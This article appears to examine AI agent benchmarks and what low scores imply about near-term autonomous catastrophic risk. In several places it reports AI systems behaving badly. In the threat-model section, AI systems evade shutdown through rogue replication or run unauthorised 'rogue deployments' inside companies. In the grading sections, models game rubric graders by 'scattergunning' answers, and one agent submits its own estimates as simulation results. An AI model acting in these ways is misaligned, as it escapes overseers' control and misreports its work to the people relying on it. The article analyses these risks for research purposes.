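# How AI agents score on expert-written benchmarks, and what low scores say about near-term autonomous threats

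## What is the argument from low scores?

Agents' Last Exam tests how well AI systems do professional work on a computer. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, built it from projects that engineers, financial analysts, biologists, animators and other practitioners had already finished in their jobs (Sun, Han and colleagues, *Agents' Last Exam*, 2026). In June 2026 the best system passed about a quarter of the tasks. Scores have risen since then, and in late November 2026 the leading system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of a revised set of 122 tasks (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*).

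Results like these have become part of a debate about catastrophic risk. The argument from low scores is that if AI cannot reliably finish a few days of ordinary engineering or accounting work, then AI that could cause a catastrophe on its own is not close.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

An *agent* is an AI model that works in a loop. It takes a step with a tool (such as a command line, a browser or desktop software), receives the result, chooses the next step, and continues until it judges the task finished. To do this, the model needs software called a *harness*, or scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. In the paper by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved the best result, 24.0%, in Codex, but scored 19.1% in a rival harness, Droid.

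An *expert-written benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks written by practitioners of a field, with a set grading method. Some benchmarks consist of questions and others require finished work, and what a score shows depends heavily on which kind it comes from.

Humanity's Last Exam, from which the Berkeley group borrowed its name, is a set of 2,500 questions. One question, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. Another asks how the forces relate on a block that slides along a rail while attached to a rod. Even the hardest questions have short answers that a grader can check immediately.

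In a talk on June 30, 2026, transcribed by Snorkel AI, Yiyou Sun, a core author of Agents' Last Exam, described a manufacturing job. The agent has to turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model, run a simulation to predict where a plastic phone shell might fail under heat, and then generate paths for a computer-controlled machine to cut the piece without a collision. An error in the model ruins every later step. At the time of the talk, no agent scored above 10% on those tasks, and none had fully passed one. Sun and colleagues say more generally that question sets test what a model knows rather than what it can do.

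### The forecast that Agents' Last Exam was built to test

Sun said the group made the exam to check widespread predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, in a remark quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. In the June talk, Sun named Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as a source of the claim. Amodei had said that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027.

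Amodei's wording was looser. In the Davos interview behind Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything*, Amodei did not know whether it would happen in 2027 and thought it might take longer, though not much longer. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises, Amodei wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" may be one to two years away. Amodei added that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years at most if exponential progress continues, but conceded that this is not certain.

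The 24.0% score is strong evidence against the view that agents could already do almost all jobs by the middle of 2026, but it cannot refute a forecast that extends into 2027 or 2028. Snorkel AI, which contributed to the benchmark, cautions in its launch post, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), that the exam measures whether agents complete tasks and does not directly forecast the labour market.

The link between low scores and catastrophe comes from forecasters, several of whom expect the danger to arrive with the same systems that outdo people at work. In his essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" of 50 million appearing around 2027, and offers this as the best way to get a handle on the risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research brings a surge in capabilities and a resulting range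 of risks to humanity. Evidence that AI does not yet outwork people is also evidence about danger for someone who holds a view of that sort, but it may be worth very little to someone who expects harm to come by another route.

### Catastrophe without a human hand

*Autonomous catastrophic capability* is the ability of an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale with little or no human help. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, cites Anthropic's 2023 policy to indicate that scale. The policy's examples are thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

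Discussions of near-term autonomous threats usually focus on five possibilities. Two of the definitions below come from the November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

- Large cyberattacks: an agent finds weaknesses in widely used software or vital infrastructure and exploits them without a person steering it.
- Biological weapons: an AI system works out how to make a dangerous pathogen and arranges its production and release.
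- Self-sustaining and self-copying AI, which METR calls rogue replication: AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down.
- Automated AI research: AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion, which need not hurt anyone directly but could cause or amplify other dangers.
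- Loss of human control: in the definition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it.

In misuse, by contrast, a person has the harmful aim and directs the AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, classifies cyberattacks and biological risks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But cyberattacks and biological weapons can belong in either category, depending on whether a person or the AI does the planning.

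The distinction matters because a human accomplice can make up for an agent's failings. A person can pick the target, notice when the agent has gone off course, restart it, and do by hand the steps it can't do. An agent that fails three projects out of four when left alone might still greatly help someone with bad intentions. Low scores on unaided work are therefore evidence about autonomous harm, but much weaker evidence about misuse. The two categories overlap, since people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly agentic system, as the Singapore paper points out. The system would then act on its own after a person released it.

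### The argument and its opposite

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument from low scores runs:

1. A catastrophe that AI causes on its own would take long, expert, unaided work.
2. Agents fail at most work of that kind.
3. This will stay so for some years.
4. So the threat of such a catastrophe is not near.

The opposing argument is just as short:

1. Some catastrophes would take only a few skills, and an agent can have those while failing at most professional work.
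2. Agents are already strong in some of the skills that matter, computer hacking among them.
3. Low scores can rise quickly.
4. So low scores do not show that the threat is far off.

The opposing argument shows only that the scores are poor grounds for confidence that a catastrophe is not near. Someone could accept it and still think the risk is small for other reasons.

Each premise of the original argument needs its own evidence. Premise 1, that catastrophe takes long expert work, depends on whether an agent that fails at professional work could still do great harm. Premise 2, that agents fail at work of that kind, depends on how graders produce a score, how agents do at professional work and models at research-level questions, and how far a score can be from what an agent can do. It also depends on how closely the tested work resembles the work a catastrophe would take. Working out cutting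 paths for a phone shell is very different from intruding into a power grid, and tests for dangerous capabilities come much closer. Premise 3, that agents will keep failing at such work, depends on how quickly low scores have risen and what they imply about how soon danger could come. The step from these premises to the conclusion needs an account of when, if ever, a low score can rule out a danger.

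### Who draws the inference

The most careful published version of this argument is in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured the model's *time horizon* rather than giving it a broad test of the professions. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On a set of mostly software tasks, the model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Using aggressive assumptions, METR projected that the trend would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours.

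METR then used task length to judge how dangerous agents could be. At that level, agents would still fail at least half the time on jobs that take an expert engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it. METR also thought that benchmarks overstated agents' abilities, because agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Speeding up AI research tenfold would probably require automating nearly all of the engineering, and rogue replication would require an agent to do complex work reliably while police and fraud teams were looking for it. METR found both unlikely, and concluded that the overall risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents over the next six months was "very low".

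METR's argument contains all the premises, but premise 3 covers six months rather than "some years". METR also qualified its conclusion. It left out misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. It relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it said that sabotage inside AI companies could cause harm without either of the abilities it had assessed.

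The *International AI Safety Report* contains a shorter inference of the same type, with premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report holds that agents cannot yet act autonomously for long enough to make loss of control real, but that the time they can do so is growing rapidly. The Singapore paper relies on the same report when it calls current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a gap in the evidence on whether, and how, today's capabilities would grow into a risk of losing control.

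Other writers often cited as sceptics make part of the argument but don't extend it to catastrophe. Udari Madhushani Sehwag worked on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects on which the best agent still scored below 5% in mid-2026. In *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Sehwag told the human-resources magazine HCAMag not to expect "a rapid jump", which is premise 3 applied to jobs. However, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a rapid increase on the same index. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a lower probability of early, full automation of AI research, partly because agents seemed unlikely to handle month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028. In *The last few months have been devastating*, the cognitive scientist Gary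 Marcus (2025) dismissed the idea that the current approach is close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability. Texas A&M University (2026) presented Humanity's Last Exam as a sign of how far AI still has to go, but it was discussing human expertise.

### Who rejects it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could bring civilisation down, raises the plainest objection to premise 1 by arguing that not every harmful outcome requires broad excellence. A narrow capability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in the right workflow. The paper also warns that a strong result on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan, adapt or carry anything out.

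The Singapore authors think current systems fall short of a loss of control, but they are concerned about one narrow skill, hacking. They want researchers to continuously monitor models with frontier-level hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case such models could power agents that conduct cyber operations entirely on their own.

METR's assessment had changed by the spring of 2026, after four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, though METR expected that to change substantially in the coming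 months. The report is consistent with the earlier finding, which concerned survival in the outside world against people trying to stop the agents, but it shows that an agent can do something worrying well before it can do the hardest version of it. Robert Wiblin, an interviewer who covers AI risk, took the report to mean that rogue AI inside an AI company is no longer purely theoretical. Wiblin wrote that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate such deployments successfully, which is a stronger claim than METR's "plausibly".

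## How is an agent's score produced?

Premise 2 of the argument from low scores is that agents fail at most long, expert work. How often they fail depends partly on what counts as failure. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fails about two tasks in three if only complete success counts, but it earns well over half of the available credit if partly finished work counts too.

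### From a finished job to a test task

One of the exam's manufacturing tasks is about injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. Engineers simulate the flow beforehand to choose pressures and cooling times. The agent must run such a simulation in Moldex3D, a specialist program, and report the results.

To build tasks like this, Sun and colleagues asked practitioners to upload past projects that had taken them days or weeks. AI tools on the submission site help them specify the job, the input files, the software, the expected product and a way to grade it. Every job must have an objective check. The team's example of a bad proposal is designing a role-playing game with monsters. Reproducing a particular existing game is acceptable, because a script can compare the copy's map and characters with the original's.

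Reviewers then judge the proposal as they would a conference paper, with verdicts from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers turn accepted proposals into tasks an agent can attempt by installing the software, writing the grading code and doing a trial run. If they find a gap, they send the task back to the expert. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct, that the tolerances are neither impossibly narrow nor too generous, and that the description gives enough information to complete the task. When the paper came out, the pool held 1,490 tasks, 323 of which were still waiting for this last check. The team published 150 and held back the others, mainly so that developers could not train models on them.

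Requiring tasks to be objectively checkable makes the scores more trustworthy but narrows what they cover. Much professional work consists of deciding what to produce, and a benchmark built from tasks with known right answers mostly leaves that out.

### One run, from start to score

The agent works in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated on a server. For the moulding task, the machine has four folders. The agent reads from one, finds the installed Moldex3D software in another and saves its work in a third. The fourth contains the reference answer, which the agent cannot access.

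The agent must open the project, enter the specified settings, simulate four stages (filling, packing, cooling and warping) and write a file of pressures, forces, times, volumes and weights. A run ends when the agent judges the job finished or reaches the five-hour limit. Only 3.8% of runs in the paper reached the limit, and the script graded whatever those runs had left in the output folder. Even if all of them would have passed with more time, the average pass rate would have been at most 3.8 percentage points higher.

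The grading script first checks that the results file exists, has the right form and contains values. It then accepts each number that is within 1% of the hidden reference value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working in the Claude Code harness, scored 0.476 out of 1. It set up the simulation correctly, but some of the numbers it submitted were its own estimates, not results from a completed simulation.

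### Gates that set the score to zero

Most tasks in the exam use *gate-and-score* grading. The script checks one or more preconditions, called gates, before it measures quality. If the work fails any gate, it scores zero.

In the task of writing cutting paths for a computer-controlled machine, the gate is that the tool must not collide with anything or gouge the part. If the paths pass, the script simulates the cutting, samples 10,000 points on the resulting surface and measures how far each lies from the reference shape. The score is then:

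score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2 mm)

If 60% of the points lie within 0.3 mm and 90% lie within 2 mm, the score is 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. A single collision would reduce it to 0. A full pass requires full credit, which by this formula means every sampled point must lie within 0.3 mm.

A collision gate makes sense, because a shop can't use a path that crashes the machine. Other gates mainly check whether the agent delivered the required files. In a music task, the agent had to transcribe an orchestral recording and deliver a printed score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot of the notation software. Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the graders could not confirm the other two, so it scored zero and nobody measured the accuracy of the notes. That grade is right for someone who wants a finished product, but it is almost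 no evidence of whether the agent can transcribe music.

Sun and colleagues grade with code wherever possible, rather than with AI judges (AI models that grade another model's work). Judge models change between releases, which could change the agents' ranking without anyone noticing. Code alone grades 93.2% of the published task types. For the rest, a model answers narrow questions about an image, such as whether an orange, sun-like circle appears in the corner of a game window, and code turns the answers into a score.

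### Human judges

Scripts are of little use for judging whether an advertisement looks professional. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, first tried rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for grading a piece of work. They found that a design could satisfy the criteria and still fall below professional standards. They therefore had people compare the agent's work with what a paid freelancer had produced for the same brief. The evaluators choose between three verdicts:

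1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

The *automation rate* is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge independently and the majority decides, with 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

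That agreement tells us little about how reliably people judge borderline work, because evaluators agree easily when nearly every project is plainly bad. When the benchmark came out, they accepted only 2.5% of the best agent's projects. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951).

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, was harder to judge because the AI and human work was closer in quality. Experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI, and took over an hour on average for each comparison. Two experts who graded the same piece agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em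 dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. If the same holds for the Remote Labor Index, its evaluators will agree less often as agents improve.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. In autumn 2025, the highest scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The two standards are not identical, but the choice of tasks must explain much of the gap.

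### Rubrics and AI judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, so some benchmarks use an AI judge to grade the agent's output against an expert's rubric. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts wrote roughly four criteria per task, each essential to the job and either true or false of the agent's output. One task requires a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places.

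The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, checks one criterion at a time. It receives the task, the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent made, but no record of how the agent worked. Its verdicts matched 98.5% of 747 human labels. It wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the agents had met and wrongly passed 1.3% of those they had not met.

The rubric's criteria originally checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could give several answers and get credit if one was correct. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". They noticed models doing it in July 2026, withheld the affected scores and built a new judge that gives zero to any criterion answered this way. Some older models' scores fell by more than 20% under the new judge, even though their instructions warned them not to hedge. However, the new judge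 wrongly fails more correct items, 8.0% compared with 5.3% for a simpler judge.

The wording of a rubric also affects how consistently AI judges apply it. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) had three AI judges grade the same 92 attempts to turn visual designs into working web pages. The judges' agreement, measured on the kappa scale (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 with rubrics written by AI models and 0.60 with rubrics written by experienced engineers. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee correct grades, because all three models can make the same mistake.

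### An AI judge that overrated the newer models

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace the people who grade the Remote Labor Index. The judge, itself an agent, inspected the freelancer's and the AI's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted a single cut-off until the judge's acceptance rate for four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then ran the judge on two newer models with the same cut-off.

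| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did, but it ranked the models in a similar order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.90, though there were only six models to rank.

The Center's explanation is that grading these projects takes the same skills as doing them. A judge has to open a 3D model in the right program and inspect its geometry, and agents are still weak at operating such programs. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured mass. A judge that looks only at the picture would miss the flaws in the model.

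The calibration probably contributed as well. Older agents mostly failed in obvious ways, so a cut-off tuned on their work may do little more than separate work that looks bad from work that looks good. Newer agents produce more work that looks good but is still unacceptable. This would explain why the ranking of models stayed accurate while their absolute scores did not, since better models also tend to produce better-looking work.

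The APEX-Agents judge does much better because its job is much easier. Most of those tasks end in a short written message, which the judge checks against a specific fact. When the work is visual or needs specialist software, an AI judge can track which agents are ahead, but it is a poor guide to their success rates, which the argument from low scores depends on. The error here was at least in a known direction, since it made agents look more capable than they were.

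### Pass rate or mean score

Agents' Last Exam has two headline measures. The *full pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent earns full credit. The *mean score* is the average grade over all tasks, with credit for partly finished work. Snorkel AI lists these results for GPT-6 Astra on version 1 of the exam:

| Tasks | Full pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier (67 tasks) | 52.2% | 82.3% |
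| Middle tier (55 tasks) | 30.9% | 51.8% |
| Hardest tier (38 tasks) | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| All tasks | 34.2% | 59.3% |

It would be misleading to say that the agent fails 66% of professional tasks, and more misleading to say that it does 59% of the work. Earning 59% of the credit doesn't mean producing 59% of the value, because some work is useful only when it's finished. A company can't file a partly completed tax return, for example.

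Agents can rank differently depending on the measure. In Snorkel AI's results for the revised exam, Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher pass rate than GPT-6 Astra, 43.4% to 42.6%, a difference of one task out of 122. But GPT-6 Astra has a higher mean score, 73.1% to 71.6%.

All-or-nothing grading is severe when a task has many requirements. Suppose a task has 20 independent criteria and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time. The chance that it meets all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Its mean score would be 95%. The arithmetic also works in the other direction:

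| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If an agent's reliability on each criterion rose from 90% to 99%, it would go from failing nearly every task to passing most of them. An agent with a low pass rate can therefore be close to competent, and a modest improvement can raise its pass rate steeply.

But real failures aren't independent. In the original APEX-Agents paper, the best agent met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task. If it met each criterion independently, it would meet all four criteria of a typical task about 2% of the time (0.395⁴). It actually passed 24.0% of tasks. Tasks with only one or two criteria explain part of the difference, but the agent also seems to have got some tasks entirely right and others mostly wrong. If so, its low pass rate reflected many tasks it could not do and relatively few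 near misses.

Whether strict grading is fair depends on the task. Vidgen and colleagues defend it by arguing that all their criteria are essential. Gupta and Chandwani object that a web page can run without errors and still violate the client's design rules, so a pass/fail test may be too weak as well as too coarse. For autonomous harm, strict grading is the relevant measure if any failed step ruins the plan, but it understates the danger if the agent can notice and repair failed steps.

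### One try or several

Agents do not give the same answer every time, so it matters how many tries they get. There are three common measures:

- *Pass@1* is the chance that a single try succeeds.
- *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds.
- *Pass^k* is the chance that all k tries succeed.

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

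pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4 = 1 − 0.5⁴) and a 6% chance of succeeding on all four (pass^4 = 0.5⁴), so its score depends heavily on which measure is used.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread across them. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 23.0% of runs on average (pass@1), but it solved 40.0% of tasks at least once (pass@8) and 11.0% all eight times (pass^8). If it had a 23% chance on every task, it would have solved about 88% at least once and almost none every time. Instead, it solved 29% of tasks on some tries but not others, and never solved 60%. The eighth try added no more than one percentage point to any agent's score.

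Bennett and colleagues found a wider gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on the revised benchmark than on the original, even though scores on the revised one are higher overall. This means agents solved a larger share of the tasks at least once but not on all four tries. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models. It solved 56.3% of tasks on all four tries, the highest share for any model, but other models with a similar pass@1 were more likely to solve a task at least once.

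The most relevant measure of danger depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Someone looking for a weakness in a program can run an agent a hundred times and needs only one success, provided they can recognise it. Pass@k is the better guide in that case, and pass@1, the usual headline figure, understates what the agent could do. An agent that has to hide from investigators for months may be stopped by its first mistake, so its chances are closer to pass^k.

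### What a few dozen tasks can show

Chance also strongly affects scores on small benchmarks. The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam has 38 tasks, so each is worth 2.6 percentage points. In the June 2026 paper, most agents passed none of them, but their true pass rates could still be above zero. An agent with a true pass rate of q on tasks of this kind has a (1 − q)³⁸ chance of failing all 38. That chance is 5% when q is about 7.6%, so a score of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to that level.

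With so few tasks, small differences between agents mean little. On version 1, Claude Opus 5.5 passed six of the hardest tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed four. The 95% confidence intervals for their true pass rates are roughly 7% to 30% and 4% to 24%.

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate, but readers can calculate rough ones because the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240. GPT-5.5's 6.25% is 15 projects, with a range of about 4% to 10%. Opus 4.8's 8.33% is 20 projects, with a range of about 6% to 12%, so the two may well be equally good. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 38 projects, has a range of about 12% to 21%, clearly above GPT-5.5's.

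Larger benchmarks give more precise scores. To estimate the uncertainty in their scores, Vidgen and colleagues drew 480 tasks at random from their benchmark's 480, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times. The leading agent scored 24.0%, with an uncertainty range of 20.7% to 27.3%, and its one-point lead over GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant.

These ranges don't account for how people chose the tasks. The APEX-Agents experts could test draft tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them after seeing the answers, which probably lowered those models' scores. Sun and colleagues reserved the top tier of Agents' Last Exam for the hardest workflows, and the published set includes that whole tier. Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate when they ran it on the full pool, which has a larger share of easier tasks than the published set.

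## How well do agents do professional work?

In November 2026, the best agents fully passed just under half of the tasks in the revised Agents' Last Exam. On the Remote Labor Index, they completed about two in five freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The top score on GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released that month, was 19.3%. Premise 2 of the argument from low scores, that agents fail most long, expert tasks, is still true on all three benchmarks, but the margin is now fairly small on the first two.

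| Benchmark | What the score measures | Leading result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1.1 | Tasks fully passed | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Late November 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1, hardest tier | Tasks fully passed | 15.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Late November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer did them | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 10, 2026 |
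| GDPx | Average score over 11 fields | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | November 26, 2026 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Tasks passed on all four tries | 56.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | Second half of 2026 |
| GDPval, original version | Work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% | Autumn 2025 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Elo rating against other models | 1861 (Claude Opus 5) | About August 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | Elo rating against other models | 1720 (Claude Opus 5) | About August 2026 |
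| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Rubric items met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | October 26, 2026 |

The measures differ, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean agents are better at that kind of work. The APEX-Agents figure is the strictest, since the agent has to succeed on all four tries. An agent that does so would also pass on any single try, so GPT-6 Astra's single-try pass rate there must be at least 56.3%, which makes premise 2 false on that benchmark.

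### Broad samples of computer work

Sun and colleagues wanted Agents' Last Exam to cover the whole range of work that people do on computers. They started from the US government's classification of occupations, grouped jobs that use similar software, and left out sectors whose core work is not digital. This gave 55 fields. Of the 122 tasks in version 1.1, Snorkel AI counts 19 each in business and finance, in computing and mathematics, and in health and medicine, but only two in law and one in the social sciences. Half of the tasks are in computing and mathematics, engineering, and the physical and life sciences, so the pass rate depends heavily on technical work. In one task the agent turns a circuit diagram into a finished board layout. In another it searches logs, settings and performance data to find out why a payment service is failing.

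GPT-6.2 Astra leads Snorkel AI's late-November ranking with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 with 46.7%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9%. The order at the top is uncertain because Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. The leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable 5.2 passed 53 of the 113, so its pass rate on the full set could be anywhere from 43.4% to 50.8%, depending on the other nine.

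Version 1.1 also seems easier than version 1, or seems to contain fewer faulty tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of version 1.1 and 38.2% of version 1, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% and 34.2%. Version 1 remains useful because Snorkel AI reports results for it by difficulty tier. Opus 5.5 passes more than half of the easiest tier, a third of the middle tier and 15.8% of the hardest.

Scores vary widely between fields. Sun and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, averaging each model's results over several harnesses. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, with mean scores between about 55% and 85%. Business and law came next at about 50% to 55%, and education was last at under 25%. Since the two models come from different companies, their similar profiles probably don't reflect one developer's choices. Sun and colleagues suggest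 that models get far more practice during training on work close to programming than on specialised professional work. The choice of tasks could also explain the differences. Version 1.1 has only two tasks in education and information, and if the earlier set had similarly few, one or two unusually hard tasks could have lowered every model's score in that field.

To learn why agents fail, Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. In about three quarters of these runs, the agent misunderstood the job or chose the wrong approach. It less often failed in carrying out a sound plan. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge of the field. An agent that doesn't know how practitioners do a job tends to write an improvised script instead of opening the program they would use.

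That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single, fairly weak agent. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in a different harness, Cursor. The model's knowledge of engineering and finance was the same in both, so gaps in that knowledge can't explain all of its failures in Claude Code. Opus 5.5 now passes nearly three times as many tasks in Claude Code, and its remaining failures may be of a different kind.

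### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that freelancers completed for pay. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the jobs came from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Of 550 initial projects, 240 passed checks for completeness and quality. These projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and half took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200. The benchmark excludes physical work, work that requires contact with the client, and work whose success becomes clear only over time, such as improving a website's position in search results.

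Claude Fable 5.2 still fails most of the 240 projects. It succeeded on 99, or 41.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 48%.

When the benchmark came out, the agents' few successes were mostly in audio work (such as sound effects and separating a voice from a recording), image generation for logos and advertisements, report writing, and data retrieval. Among the failures, 45.6% were amateurish in quality and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. These figures add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways.

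By July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 15.8%, the failures that the Center for AI Safety chose as examples looked much closer to finished work. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier agents, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. Another client supplied only a voiceover and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer agents' animations were smoother and followed the sound better. The Center displayed three Fable 5 projects and judged that no client would accept any of them as finished work.

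The Center also found that agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. The agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick jobs for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

This result complicates arguments that use task length to measure agents' capability, as METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. METR's tasks were mostly in software, and the Center accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI. Across a mix of professions, length may not predict difficulty because the kind of work matters more. Ten hours of coding may be easier for an agent than one hour of transcribing music by ear. The pooled data don't rule out that longer projects are harder within a single profession.

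### Office documents and analysis

OpenAI's GDPval focuses on documents, spreadsheets and presentations, although some tasks involve video, audio or design files. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and, within each, the highest-paid occupations that are mainly digital. Patwardhan and colleagues built the full set of 1,320 tasks from work that experts in those occupations had produced.

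GDPval's main weakness is that it doesn't test whether an agent can find the information it needs. SemiAnalysis complains that every prompt supplies all the necessary details, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In a real job, gathering those details can be a large part of the work. A good GDPval score is therefore evidence that an agent can write a sound report from a complete brief, but weaker evidence that it could replace the person who usually prepares the brief.

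The 47.6% in the table is also old, dating from autumn 2025, before any of the current leading agents existed. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK, but the difference alone doesn't show how well either model did.

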